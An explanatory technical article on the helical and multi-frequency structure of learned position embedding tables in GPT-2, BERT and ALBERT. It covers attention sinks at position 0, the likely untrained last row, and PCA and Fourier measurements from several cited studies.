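# The helical structure of learned position embeddings in GPT-2 and similar models

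## Position vectors and how their shape is measured

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and Google released BERT in 2018. Both language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Both also contain a position table, with one row for each place in the input. The first token gets row 0, the next gets row 1, and so on, whatever the tokens are. Training sets the numbers in this table, and nobody prescribes a pattern for them. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* (Yedidia, 2023) showed that in GPT-2 the rows nevertheless trace a curve close to a helix, the shape of a corkscrew.

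### Why attention needs position

Transformers move information between tokens by attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the design. Attention works on hidden states, a hidden state being the vector that the model holds for one token at a given layer. Trained matrices turn each hidden state x_i into a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The score of token i for token j is the inner product of a query and a key (multiply entry by entry, then add up), divided by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each:

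s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_k

The softmax function converts the scores of token i into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. *Alice's Adventures in a differentiable wonderland* (Scardapane, 2024) compares this to a dictionary lookup that returns a blend of entries, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. The smallest GPT-2 model, GPT-2 small, runs twelve of these operations, called heads, in parallel in each of its twelve layers, and each query and key has 64 numbers.

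In the score formula, i and j are only labels. If two tokens swap places, their queries and keys move with them, and the score between any two tokens stays the same. Scardapane proves this using a matrix P that reorders the tokens. The table of scores S becomes P S Pᵀ, softmax preserves the reordering because it works row by row, and the reordered values cancel the Pᵀ on the right. The output is the old output in a new order. Cirrincione (2026), in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, extends the argument to all layers by induction and concludes that a transformer without position information cannot solve any task in which word order matters. Such a transformer would give the word "dog" the same output in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog".

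The proof does not carry over unchanged to GPT-2, because GPT-2 has a causal mask that stays fixed when the tokens move. GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, so the mask prevents each token from using later ones. It sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Token 5 therefore averages over six tokens and token 500 over 501, and deeper layers could in principle recover something about order from that difference. Within a single layer, though, swapping two earlier tokens still changes nothing for the tokens after them. Yedidia describes the position table as the only way GPT-2 can identify where a token stood. That is a little too strong for a model with a causal mask, but the table is certainly the direct way. The proof applies in full to BERT, which has no causal mask.

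### How GPT-2 and BERT supply it

The remedy is addition. Before the first layer, the model looks up the token vector t_i, which stands for the word or word piece, and the position vector p_i, which is row i of the position table, and adds them:

x_i = t_i + p_i

In OpenAI's code for GPT-2, a copy of which is on DagsHub, a single line adds the position vectors to the token vectors, and this happens nowhere else in the network. GPT-2 small's position table has 1,024 rows and 768 columns, or 786,432 numbers. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, doubled the number of rows from the 512 of the first GPT. All four of their model sizes take inputs of up to 1,024 tokens, while the width of the vectors grows from 768 in the smallest to 1,600 in the largest.

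BERT's table has 512 rows. Its input is the sum of a token vector, a position vector and a third trained vector that marks which passage the token belongs to, because BERT often reads two passages at once. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used sequences of 128 tokens for the first 90% of training steps to save computing time. They used sequences of 512 tokens for the last 10%, which they say was to learn the position vectors. Three quarters of the rows were therefore trained only in the last 10% of steps.

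OpenAI's code fills the position table with random noise before training, drawing each entry independently from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. Two random vectors of 768 entries are nearly perpendicular, so row 5 is initially no more similar to row 6 than to row 900. Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that the architecture places no constraint on how neighbouring rows differ. Any order in the finished table must therefore have come from training.

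The shape of the table matters because position vectors enter the attention scores. Cirrincione writes the score with the sum left visible, where M is the product of the trained query matrix and the transposed key matrix:

s_ij = (t_i + p_i) M (t_j + p_j)ᵀ / √d_k

This product expands into four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. The last term, p_i M p_jᵀ, is the same for every text. A head can use this term alone to attend to the previous token, whatever the words are, if the geometry of the position vectors allows it.

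One step stands between the sum and the scores. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to every hidden state before attention, an operation that *Layer Normalization* (2016) introduced to steady the training of deep networks. For a hidden state x whose entries have mean μ and variance σ²,

LayerNorm(x) = g · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

where g and b are trained vectors that rescale and shift each entry, and ε is a tiny constant (0.00001 in GPT-2) that prevents division by zero. Before g and b act, every hidden state has practically the same length, √768 or about 27.7. Doubling both the token vector and the position vector would therefore change almost nothing in the first layer's attention. Their directions count, and so does the size of one relative to the other. The four-part formula is accordingly only a guide to GPT-2, since LayerNorm divides each hidden state by a number that depends on the token as well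 as on the position.

### The fixed table of 2017

Training is not the only way to fill a position table. Vaswani and colleagues wrote theirs down by formula, using waves. With pos for the position, d for the width of the vectors (512 in their base model) and i for the number of a pair of columns:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d))

Each pair of columns holds a sine and a cosine of the same wavelength. The wavelength grows by a constant factor with each pair, from 2π (about six positions) towards 10,000 · 2π (about 63,000). Over 1,024 positions, 114 of the 256 pairs do not complete a full turn. Li compares the pairs to clock hands turning at different speeds, where fast hands distinguish neighbouring positions but soon repeat, and slow hands show which turn the fast ones are on.

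Because each sine is paired with a cosine, moving k positions along the text rotates every sine-cosine pair by a fixed angle, wherever the move starts. The same matrix therefore maps the vector at any position to the vector k places later. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) derives this from the addition formulas for sine and cosine. Vaswani and colleagues chose the waves because they hoped this property would make it easy for the network to learn to attend by relative position. Li shows that it also makes the inner product of two position vectors a sum of cosines of their distance, regardless of where they are in the text. Li cautions that attention never uses this inner product directly, because the trained query and key matrices come in between, and the network still has to learn to exploit the regularity.

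Vaswani and colleagues also tried a trained table in place of the formula and got "nearly identical" results in translation. They kept the formula because it might work on texts longer than those in training. A trained table cannot do this. GPT-2's, for example, has no row for a 1,025th token. Most current language models instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) counts these encodings among the industry standards.

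### Eight positions on a helix

A table of 1,024 rows and 768 columns is too large to inspect by eye, so researchers use three tools to find the shape its rows form. A toy table with eight rows and three columns is enough to demonstrate all three.

| Position | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
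| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | 0.7 |

Column A is a cosine and column B is a sine of the same frequency, where frequency means the number of full turns over the length of the table. The frequency here is two, because the table has eight rows and each step is a quarter turn. Two perpendicular directions that carry a sine and a cosine of the same frequency form a rotation pair, and the position moves around a circle in their plane. Positions 0 and 4 would coincide on the circle alone, but column C separates them by rising steadily from row to row. A curve that turns in one plane while advancing along another direction is a helix. The literature on GPT-2 also uses the word more loosely, for curves with several rotation pairs at different frequencies.

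In a trained model, the circle and the rise are spread across columns, as if the toy helix had been rotated at random in a space of 768 dimensions. Every column holds some mixture of the cosine, the sine and the rise, so no single column shows the curve.

**Principal component analysis** (PCA) undoes the tilt. It subtracts the average row from every row, finds the direction along which the rows spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. A direction's explained variance is its share of the total spread, which is the sum of squared distances from the average row. In the toy table, the first three directions explain 46%, 41% and 13% of the spread, and the rest of the 768 directions explain none. In a table of pure noise the same size as GPT-2 small's, the first three directions would together explain between 1% and 2%, so a large share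 in a few directions is a sign of real structure.

PCA does not quite return the three original columns. The circle on its own would give two equal shares of the variance. But over only two turns the rise is correlated with the waves, so the leading direction tilts about 22 degrees out of the plane of the circle and includes part of the rise. More turns would weaken this correlation. PCA also ignores the order of the rows. Shuffling them does not change the directions or the shares, and the helix appears only when someone plots the points and joins them in order of position.

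The **Gram matrix** keeps the order. It is the table of inner products between all pairs of position vectors, with p_i · p_j in row i and column j, and tilting the helix leaves it untouched, so it needs no search for good directions. For the toy table its first row, which compares position 0 with all eight positions, reads:

1.49, 0.35, −0.79, 0.07, 0.93, −0.21, −1.35, −0.49

The values fall and rise with a period of four positions, which reflects the circle. Without column C, the row would be 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0, and each later row would be the same pattern shifted along, because the inner product of two points on a circle depends only on the angle between them. With column C, pairs of positions the same distance apart can have different inner products. Positions 0 and 2 have an inner product of −0.79, while positions 2 and 4 have −1.03. We can therefore test how far rotation accounts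 for a real embedding table by checking how closely the values in its Gram matrix depend on distance alone.

Once the average row is subtracted, the Gram matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix used in PCA, and these eigenvalues determine how much variance each component explains. Cirrincione uses this algebra in the other direction, starting from statistical distances between the words typical of each place in a text and computing position vectors that reproduce those distances as closely as possible.

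To find frequencies, researchers take the **discrete Fourier transform** of a column. This compares the column with waves of 0, 1, 2 and more full turns. For a column c of n entries and a frequency k, it computes

A_k = Σ c_i cos(2πki/n) and B_k = Σ c_i sin(2πki/n)

and the strength of the frequency is √(A_k² + B_k²). In the toy table column A has a strength of 4 at frequency 2 and zero at frequencies 0, 1, 3 and 4. So does column B. The two differ only in that the whole strength of column A comes from the cosine sum and that of column B from the sine sum, which is how a rotation pair looks to this tool: equal strength at one frequency, a quarter turn out of step.

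Column C rises steadily and contains no wave, but its Fourier transform still shows strengths of 2.09, 1.13, 0.87 and 0.80 at frequencies 1 to 4. The transform treats a column as one period of a repeating pattern, so a steady rise becomes a ramp that drops back to the bottom after every eighth row, and it takes waves of every frequency to build that drop. A wave that makes two and a half turns spreads over neighbouring frequencies for the same reason. In a trained table, strength at frequency 1 can therefore come from a single slow turn or from a drift between one end of the table and the other. Plotting the column is the simplest way to tell which.

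## The helix in GPT-2 small

### The columns that vary with position

The 768 columns of GPT-2 small's position table fall into two clearly separate groups. In most columns, the entries all stay close to zero. The entries in a small group of columns vary far more and account for nearly all the difference between position vectors. The strongest directions in the table put most of their weight on about 40 columns. GPT-2 small's curve is therefore tilted mostly within a few dozen columns, whereas the toy helix is tilted at random through all 768 dimensions.

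Plotting one of these columns against position gives a wave that is only roughly a sine. Its sides are straight enough that it is closer to a triangle wave. The difference is small, because a perfect triangle wave has 98.6% of its variance in a single sine and the rest in faster ones. The waves swing around zero, and their averages are somewhat smaller than the typical swing. Yedidia, in *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, credits an earlier Reddit post with noticing that many single entries roughly follow a sine wave.

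Plotting two of the columns against each other, with one dot for each position, produces figures that look a little like Lissajous curves. A point draws a Lissajous curve when each of its two coordinates follows a sine wave. Waves of the same frequency draw a circle or an ellipse if they are a quarter turn out of step, and a straight line if they are exactly in step. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, they can draw a figure of eight or a parabola, depending on how they line up. Flat views of a tilted helix, or of a curve with several rotation pairs, would look like these plots.

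The waves also have a fine jitter from row to row. The plots don't show whether it is leftover noise or information that the network uses. But averaging neighbouring rows in groups of ten hardly changes GPT-2 small's output, so the network probably makes little use of the jitter.

It is odd that position favours particular columns, because attention and the feed-forward networks multiply hidden states by full matrices, which could read a wave from any direction in the 768-dimensional space as easily as from a single column. LayerNorm is the exception, since its trained vector g rescales each column separately. The first layer's g scales down the columns where position varies most, while the later layers' g mostly changes only a few unusual columns. Training may gather position into so few columns because LayerNorm can then adjust its strength without affecting much else, but this is a guess.

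### Three components and a remainder

The Lissajous figures show the curve only two columns at a time. In July 2023 Yedidia applied PCA to the full table and found that three components explain about 90% of the variance, compared with 1% to 2% for pure noise. When each position vector is plotted as a point in these three dimensions, the points wind around an axis while advancing along it. Their colours run from dark blue for the first positions to dark red for the last.

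Yedidia had expected the vectors to occupy few dimensions, because an engineer could record position in a single column, as 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 1,023, and leave the other 767 columns for the words. The position vectors would then lie on a straight line. The vectors learned in training are almost as compact, occupying three dimensions out of 768, but they form a helix.

The remaining tenth of the variance, beyond the third component, probably contains some structure as well as noise. Capturing the table really well takes about thirty directions. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, found a similar pattern in the network's middle layers. They ran 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2 and averaged the hidden states over the passages and these layers, which removed most of the influence of individual words and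 left what depends on position. When they reduced the averages to six components and plotted all 15 pairs, every pair showed a clear pattern along the sequence.

This is good evidence that the curve persists through several layers of processing, but weaker evidence about the position embedding table, because the attention and feed-forward steps in between could have added some of the extra dimensions. It is also somewhat unclear which model the plots show. Ning and colleagues name GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, but number its layers from 0 to 11, which fits GPT-2 small.

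### The frayed beginning

At the dark blue end of the helix, where the text begins, the points stray from the coil. Yedidia suspected that the earliest position vectors partly occupy different dimensions from the rest, and tested this by removing the first 100 rows and repeating the PCA on the other 924. The remaining points no longer strayed from the coil, and the first three components explained a substantially larger share of the variance. The removed rows make up just under 10% of the table but must have accounted for a much larger share of the variance that the helix leaves unexplained.

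A second PCA, on the first 100 rows alone, showed the first positions spread widely apart. Yedidia concluded that OpenAI's models distinguish the first few tokens more sharply than later ones. PCA chooses new directions for each set of rows, so this plot is not an enlargement of the helix's frayed end. Both PCAs still show that the early rows differ from one another in ways the main helix does not capture. These rows also vary more in length than later ones. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found only moderate variation in length after the first 100 positions.

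The causal mask may contribute, because under it 1,018 later tokens can attend to position 5 but only 23 can attend to position 1,000. An early position vector therefore affects many more predictions, so there is more to gain in training from making it distinctive. But the mask cannot be the full explanation, because the GPT-2 models that Stanford trained have the same mask, and removing their first 100 rows made very little difference.

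### Position 0 and the attention sink

Row 0 lies so far from the curve that Yedidia left it out of every plot. Yedidia linked this to the special token that marks text boundaries, which GPT-2 users generally place at position 0. Later work on attention suggests that the explanation involves the position vector rather than the token.

In GPT-2, position 0 is an attention sink, which means it attracts a large share of attention almost regardless of the text's subject. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured this in GPT-2 small on 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, drawn equally from ordinary English, mathematics problems and program code. From the fourth layer to the eleventh, tokens in the second half of the input gave position 0 an average of 56% of their attention.

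Their explanation starts with a detail that the simple score formula leaves out. GPT-2 adds a trained constant vector, the query bias b_q, to every query. When the score of token i for token j is multiplied out, one of the terms is

Δ_j = b_q · (x_j W_k)

where W_k is the trained matrix that produces keys. The token i does not appear in this term. Whatever value Δ_j has, it raises or lowers the score that every token gives to token j. In most heads of the deeper layers it is far larger for position 0 than for any other position.

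The extra size comes from the first layer's feed-forward network. Each layer of GPT-2 has such a network, which transforms every token's hidden state separately after attention has combined information across tokens. Ran-Milo and colleagues fed it the bare position vectors and added each result to the vector that went in:

e_i = p_i + F(p_i)

Here F is the feed-forward network. For position 0, three entries of the result, in columns 138, 378 and 447, are each more than 15 standard deviations from the average entry. In almost all layers, the query bias and the key matrix combine to give these columns the largest weights. Multiplying the large entries by these large weights makes Δ_0 very large.

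The formula for e_i ignores the first layer's attention and LayerNorm, so it is an approximation. For position 0 it is a fairly good one. With those steps included, the change that the position vector makes to the first layer's output still points in much the same direction as e_0, with a median cosine similarity of 0.76. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

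Ran-Milo and colleagues then changed parts of the model and measured how much of the sink remained.

| Change | Sink remaining |
|---|---|
| Give position 0 the position vector of position 1 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 99.7% |
| Set every query bias to zero | 44.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 50.3% |
| Leave columns 138, 378 and 447 out of the keys | 65.2% |
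| Leave three random columns out of the keys | 100.0% |

The first and third results show that the identity of the first token hardly matters in the finished model, but replacing row 0 with its neighbour almost removes the sink. If row 0 continued the helix smoothly instead of being an outlier, it would be very similar to row 1, which does not produce a sink. Row 0 therefore has to differ from row 1 in a way that the feed-forward network responds to.

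That is a reason for row 0 to stand apart, but it does not prove that training moved it for this purpose. Ran-Milo and colleagues studied the model only after training, so they did not observe the sink forming. GPT-2 small produces its sink through an unusual row 0, but they point out that models without query biases, without feed-forward networks or without any position encoding also develop sinks.

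The sink's signal is also largely separate from the helix. Column 138, where the feed-forward network writes one of its enormous values, hardly varies across the position table, so it contributes little to the helix. A test by Ran-Milo and colleagues fits this. When they exchanged the parts of the first feed-forward network's output at positions 0 and 1 that lie along e_0 and e_1, only 6.2% of the sink remained. When they instead exchanged the parts along the raw position vectors p_0 and p_1, 99.0% remained, so later layers evidently depend on the processed signal.

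The very large entries also make plots of hidden states harder to read. Ning and colleagues found that the hidden state at position 0 is much longer than the others in the middle layers, and they often had to leave it out or rescale every vector to the same length before they could see any other pattern.

### Position 1,023 and the missing target

The last row is an outlier too, and Yedidia did not know why. A likely explanation is that it was never trained.

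GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, so in a training window of 1,024 tokens, the correct answer for each position from 0 to 1,022 is the token at the next position. The answer for position 1,023 would be a token beyond the end of the window. A program that takes its answers from the same window has nothing to compare the last prediction with, so it has to leave that prediction out.

If the last prediction does not count toward the training error, row 1,023 receives no training signal. The row enters the network only through the last token's hidden state, and the causal mask stops every earlier token from attending to that token, so the row can affect only the last prediction. Changing the row would therefore not change the training error, and its gradient (the quantity training uses to adjust the row) would be exactly zero at every step.

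At least two widely used pieces of software work this way. In *GPT-2 shift logits and labels*, a discussion on a forum run by the AI company Hugging Face, a user asks why the company's version of GPT-2 ignores the last prediction and is told that it has no label. The loss function in the *transformer_lens.utilities.lm_utils module* of TransformerLens, a code library for studying language models, also ignores the last prediction.

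*Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model* plots the position table of a much smaller model, distributed with TransformerLens. Its rows also form a helix, except that row 1,023 lies almost exactly at the origin of the first two components, where an untrained row of small random numbers would be. Row 0 is unusual in this model as well, because its inner products with nearby rows are small and negative, while those between other neighbouring rows are positive.

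That post suggests a different reason for the last row: no later token attends to position 1,023, so its vector may matter less. But then the rows should drift off the curve gradually, since one later token can attend to position 1,022, two can attend to position 1,021, and so on. A missing target would cause a sudden break at a single row, which better fits Yedidia's description, in which only the very last position stands out.

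It is an inference that row 1,023 of GPT-2's table was never trained, because OpenAI released the code that runs the model but not the code that trained it. OpenAI could have used windows of 1,025 tokens, which would have given the last position a next token to predict. The inference can be checked against the released weights. Each row starts as random noise with a length of about 0.28. If row 1,023 was never trained, it should still have about that length, or less if the training method steadily shrank unused weights, and it should not resemble row 1,022.

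### Sharing 768 dimensions with the words

GPT-2 adds position vectors to token vectors, so both share the same 768 dimensions. If they varied along the same directions, the network would have trouble distinguishing a change of token from a change of position. Joining the two vectors end to end would avoid this problem but make every hidden state longer. Training seems to have made them vary along nearly separate directions within the original 768 dimensions.

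The first sign of this is in GPT-2's 50,257 token vectors. In most columns, their entries have similar spreads and averages near zero. In a minority of columns, the entries vary less and their average is further from zero. Most of these columns belong to the cluster where position varies strongly. The separation between token and position is incomplete, since the tokens still vary in those columns more than necessary.

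In reply to a reader's question, Yedidia plotted GPT-2 small's token and position vectors together and reported that most of the token vectors' length lies outside the three dimensions of the helix.

A comparison of the strongest directions in the two tables covers more than three dimensions. It uses singular value decomposition, which ranks directions much as PCA does but without first subtracting the average row. The 30 strongest directions of the position table capture it very well. The token table has no such shortcut, and its content is spread over a large part of the 768 dimensions. For each token direction v_j, ranked from strongest to weakest, one can then calculate

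overlap_j = v_jᵀ Π v_j

where Π is the matrix that projects a vector onto the 30 position directions. An overlap of 0 means that the token direction is perpendicular to all 30, and an overlap of 1 means that it lies entirely within the space they span. The 768 overlaps must add up to 30. If the two tables had nothing to do with each other, each overlap would therefore be around 30/768, or 0.04. In GPT-2 small most of the overlap instead falls on the weakest token directions. Position occupies the part of the space that the token vectors use least.

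A little overlap also appears at the opposite end of the ranking, among the strongest token directions. The average token vector may explain it, because the strongest token direction is almost exactly the direction of that average, and the average is large in many of the columns where position varies. Overlap with the average should do little harm, since a component that every token shares does not help distinguish one token from another. It is unclear why the average is large in those columns.

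Gibson compared the vectors themselves and found a maximum cosine similarity of 0.15 between token and position vectors. That maximum came from a glitch token, one of a few odd vocabulary entries on which language models behave erratically. Random vectors would give a similar maximum. Two random vectors of 768 entries typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, and the largest value among the 51 million possible token-position pairs would be roughly 0.2. The comparison of directions is better evidence, because chance overlap would have been spread evenly.

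The first layer's weights reflect the same division. Its query and key matrices align with the strongest position directions much more closely than chance would predict, so position can directly affect the attention scores. Its feed-forward network is strongly sensitive to the main token directions and nearly insensitive to the main position directions. The attention sink, however, depends on the same network responding very strongly to row 0. Both findings can hold if the network responds to the part of row 0 that lies off the helix and ignores the part that lies on it.

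## Which frequencies the position vectors contain

A corkscrew turns at a single frequency. GPT-2 small's position table contains several, because its five strongest directions follow roughly sinusoidal waves that differ in frequency, and a three-dimensional plot can show only some of them. A sum of rotations has room for all of them:

p_i = m + Σ_k a_k (cos(ω_k i) u_k + sin(ω_k i) v_k)

The vector m is the centre of the curve, and it equals the mean position vector if every wave makes a whole number of turns. Each k stands for one rotation pair. Its directions u_k and v_k have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to those of every other pair. In their plane, the position moves around a circle of radius a_k, turning by the angle ω_k at each step. For a wave that makes f turns over a table of n rows, ω_k is 360 · f/n degrees. Real tables follow the formula only approximately because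 they also contain jitter and outlying rows.

A sine or cosine that makes a whole number of turns has a variance of one half. A rotation pair therefore contributes a variance of a_k²/2 along each of u_k and v_k, and PCA returns it as two components with equal explained variance. Two pairs separate cleanly only when their radii differ, because if the radii are the same, all four components have equal variance and PCA may return any mixture of them. PCA can also return sine-shaped components from smooth data that contains no rotations, so the components alone do not prove that the formula is right.

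### When a sum of rotations looks like a helix

Two rotation pairs need four dimensions, so a plot of three components can show one complete pair and half of another. Whether the plot looks like a helix depends on which pair rotates more slowly.

Suppose that the complete pair makes four turns over 1,024 positions, while a slower wave makes only half a turn. (These numbers are invented for the example.) Over half a turn, the negative of a cosine rises from −1 to 1 without ever coming back down, so the coil climbs. Its height at the start and after each of the four turns is

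−1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1

In a strict helix, where the height rises by the same amount at every step, the values would be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The slow wave squeezes the coils together at both ends, but the curve still looks like a corkscrew.

The half turn also has a sine part, which rises until the middle of the table and then falls. It holds only 16% of the half turn's variance, and the part that climbs holds the other 84%. The axis of the coil therefore bends like a bow in a fourth dimension, so the bend isn't visible in the three-dimensional plot.

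Other combinations produce different shapes. If the plot shows both directions of the slow wave and one direction of a faster wave, the points go around a ring while moving up and down, like the rim of a crown. If the plot shows only one direction of the slow wave, and that wave completes a full cycle, the coil climbs and then descends through itself.

A strict helix and a set of rotation pairs also differ in how far the positions lie from the centre. With rotation pairs alone the distance is the same everywhere, because cos² + sin² = 1:

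|p_i − m|² = Σ_k a_k²

In a strict helix, the two ends are farther from the centre than the middle is. Gibson found only moderate variation in the length of GPT-2's position vectors after the first 100, which fits rotation pairs somewhat better. This does not rule out a strict helix, because if a helix is as tall as it is wide, its ends are only 41% farther from the centre than its middle.

### Why triangle waves add odd harmonics

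The formula uses pure sines and cosines, while the single columns of GPT-2 small look more like triangle waves. A triangle wave of height 1 is itself a sum of sines:

T(x) = (8/π²) · (sin x − sin 3x / 9 + sin 5x / 25 − …)

The faster sines are harmonics of the main frequency, and only odd multiples occur because the second half of each cycle is the first half turned upside down. After half a cycle of the main wave, sin 3x and sin 5x have also changed sign, but sin 2x and sin 4x are unchanged, so adding any even multiple would break this symmetry.

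The Fourier transform of a triangle wave with four turns also has small peaks at 12 and 20 turns. The peak at 12 turns has a ninth of the main wave's amplitude, and so 1/81 of its variance. These small peaks describe the corners of the main wave and add no independent information about position, so counting them as further rotation pairs would be a mistake. They can usually be recognized by their size.

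### Position tables in twelve BERT and ALBERT models

The most detailed measurements come from BERT and ALBERT, a lighter relative whose token and position vectors have only 128 entries. In *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) ran PCA separately on the position vectors and token vectors of four released BERT models and eight released ALBERT models. Each model's position table has 512 rows. For comparison, they included a table filled by the 2017 sine and cosine formula.

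The table gives the share of variance in the leading components, and the number of components needed to reach half of the variance.

| Model | Position: top 3 | Position: top 5 | Position: top 10 | Position: half | Token: top 3 | Token: top 5 | Token: top 10 | Token: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | 28% | 37% | 52% | 10 | – | – | – | – |
| ALBERT base v1 | 50% | 69% | 99% | 4 | 7% | 11% | 19% | 37 |
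| ALBERT base v2 | 44% | 67% | 100% | 4 | 11% | 15% | 21% | 39 |
| ALBERT large v1 | 45% | 63% | 95% | 4 | 8% | 12% | 20% | 34 |
| ALBERT large v2 | 40% | 61% | 96% | 4 | 9% | 13% | 20% | 39 |
| ALBERT xlarge v1 | 34% | 51% | 88% | 5 | 9% | 13% | 23% | 27 |
| ALBERT xlarge v2 | 31% | 49% | 89% | 6 | 9% | 13% | 21% | 33 |
| ALBERT xxlarge v1 | 27% | 41% | 68% | 7 | 8% | 11% | 18% | 39 |
| ALBERT xxlarge v2 | 29% | 44% | 72% | 6 | 7% | 11% | 18% | 39 |
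| BERT base uncased | 25% | 38% | 62% | 8 | 9% | 10% | 12% | 185 |
| BERT base cased | 28% | 42% | 64% | 7 | 5% | 7% | 10% | 164 |
| BERT large uncased | 23% | 33% | 53% | 10 | 7% | 8% | 10% | 238 |
| BERT large cased | 27% | 41% | 65% | 7 | 7% | 8% | 11% | 198 |

In every model the position vectors occupy far fewer dimensions than the token vectors. Four to ten components hold half of the position vectors' variance, compared with 27 to 39 for the token vectors in ALBERT and 164 to 238 in BERT. The position tables are also far from random. If they were noise, the first three components would hold about 5% of the variance in a table of ALBERT's size and about 2% in one of BERT base's size.

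Wennberg and Henter point out that PCA can overstate the dimension of a curved shape. A position vector depends only on the position, a single number, so a smooth curve through the position vectors is one-dimensional however many directions it winds through. A curve that needs ten components winds through ten directions, but it can still be a simple curve.

The comparison with the fixed formula is less clear-cut. ALBERT base is much more concentrated than the fixed table, but BERT large uncased is slightly less concentrated in its first three and first five components, and about equal at ten. Two tables can have similar shares of variance in their leading components and still trace different curves. The fixed table in this comparison has 128 columns, which form 64 rotation pairs, and 33 of those pairs do not complete a turn in 512 positions. Over that range, the slow waves all look like gentle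 ramps and arcs, so PCA merges them into a few strong components. The faster pairs share the rest of the variance fairly evenly.

### Four frequencies in ALBERT base v2

The leading ten components are smooth waves when plotted against position. They come in pairs with similar periods, like a sine and a cosine. The order of the pairs and their frequencies vary between models. Wennberg and Henter published these plots only for the four ALBERT v2 models, so their evidence for BERT is mainly the variance shares.

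They report frequencies for one model, ALBERT base v2. A Fourier transform of its components has peaks at 1, 5, 15 and 49 turns over the 512 positions in the embedding table. Dividing 512 by the number of turns gives each wave's period in tokens, and dividing 360 degrees by the period gives the angle per token. The last two columns show where two neighbouring positions fall on each circle if every wave starts at zero degrees.

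| Turns | Period in tokens | Step per token | Angle at position 200 | Angle at position 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 0.70° | 140.6° | 141.3° |
| 5 | 102.4 | 3.5° | 343.1° | 346.6° |
| 15 | 34.1 | 10.5° | 309.4° | 319.9° |
| 49 | 10.4 | 34.5° | 50.6° | 85.1° |

The periods are approximate because the transform tests only whole numbers of turns. A peak at 49 could come from a wave of 48.6 or 49.3 turns, but the period would be nearly the same. The uncertainty matters more for a peak at one turn, which could also come from a steady drift. For ALBERT base v2, a scatter plot of the first two components rules out a steady drift, because the positions go around a circle and almost complete one full turn.

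The four peaks are almost certainly separate waves. Some could in principle be harmonics of a triangle wave, since 5 is an odd multiple of 1 and 15 is an odd multiple of 5, but harmonics would be much weaker. The third harmonic of a triangle wave would have little more than 1% of the main wave's variance. In ALBERT base v2, the first three components average nearly 15% of the variance each, and the sixth to the tenth still average between 6% and 7%. With two components each, the four waves account for eight of the ten components. Wennberg and Henter give the four frequencies as examples, so there may be a fifth pair.

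### How slow and fast waves locate a position

Li's comparison of rotation pairs with clock hands applies to these four waves. For example, suppose the true position is 200 and each angle reading may be off by up to 15 degrees.

On the slowest circle, 15 degrees corresponds to 21 positions. The angle therefore leaves 43 candidates, which are all the positions from 179 to 221. Taking the faster waves into account one at a time shortens the list:

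- With the 5-turn wave, nine candidates remain, from 196 to 204.
- With the 15-turn wave, only 199, 200 and 201 remain.
- With the 49-turn wave, only 200 remains.

The fastest wave alone would also leave 43 candidates, but because it repeats every 10.4 tokens, they would be scattered over the whole table, with gaps of 10, 11 or sometimes 21 positions. It does, however, separate neighbours well. Positions 200 and 201 are less than one degree apart on the slowest circle and more than 34 degrees apart on the fastest. If all four circles had the same radius, the 49-turn pair would account for 90% of the squared distance between neighbouring position vectors. Even with half the variance of each of the other pairs, it would account for 82%.

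The middle waves are also needed to identify a position. The slowest and fastest waves alone can't distinguish position 200 from 179 or 221, because each is 21 tokens away, which is almost exactly two periods of the fastest wave. The 5-turn wave rules out 179 and 221, since 21 tokens is a fifth of its period.

Training has fitted these frequencies to the length of the table, whereas the 2017 formula ignores that length. For vectors of eight entries, Li gives the formula's four frequencies as 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. Over 512 positions these waves make about 81, 8, 0.8 and 0.08 turns, so the last two never complete a turn. The formula's constant of 10,000 sets this spacing, and Li notes that other values would be equally correct mathematically. Wennberg and Henter suggest, but did not build, a compromise between a formula and a fully learned table, in which position vectors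 consist of sines and cosines but training adjusts the frequencies.

### The comparison with binary digits

Wennberg and Henter observe that ALBERT models often use about ten components. They suggest that each component may work somewhat like a binary digit, with a sine or cosine curve splitting the positions into two groups. Nine binary digits are enough to number 512 positions, because 2⁹ = 512.

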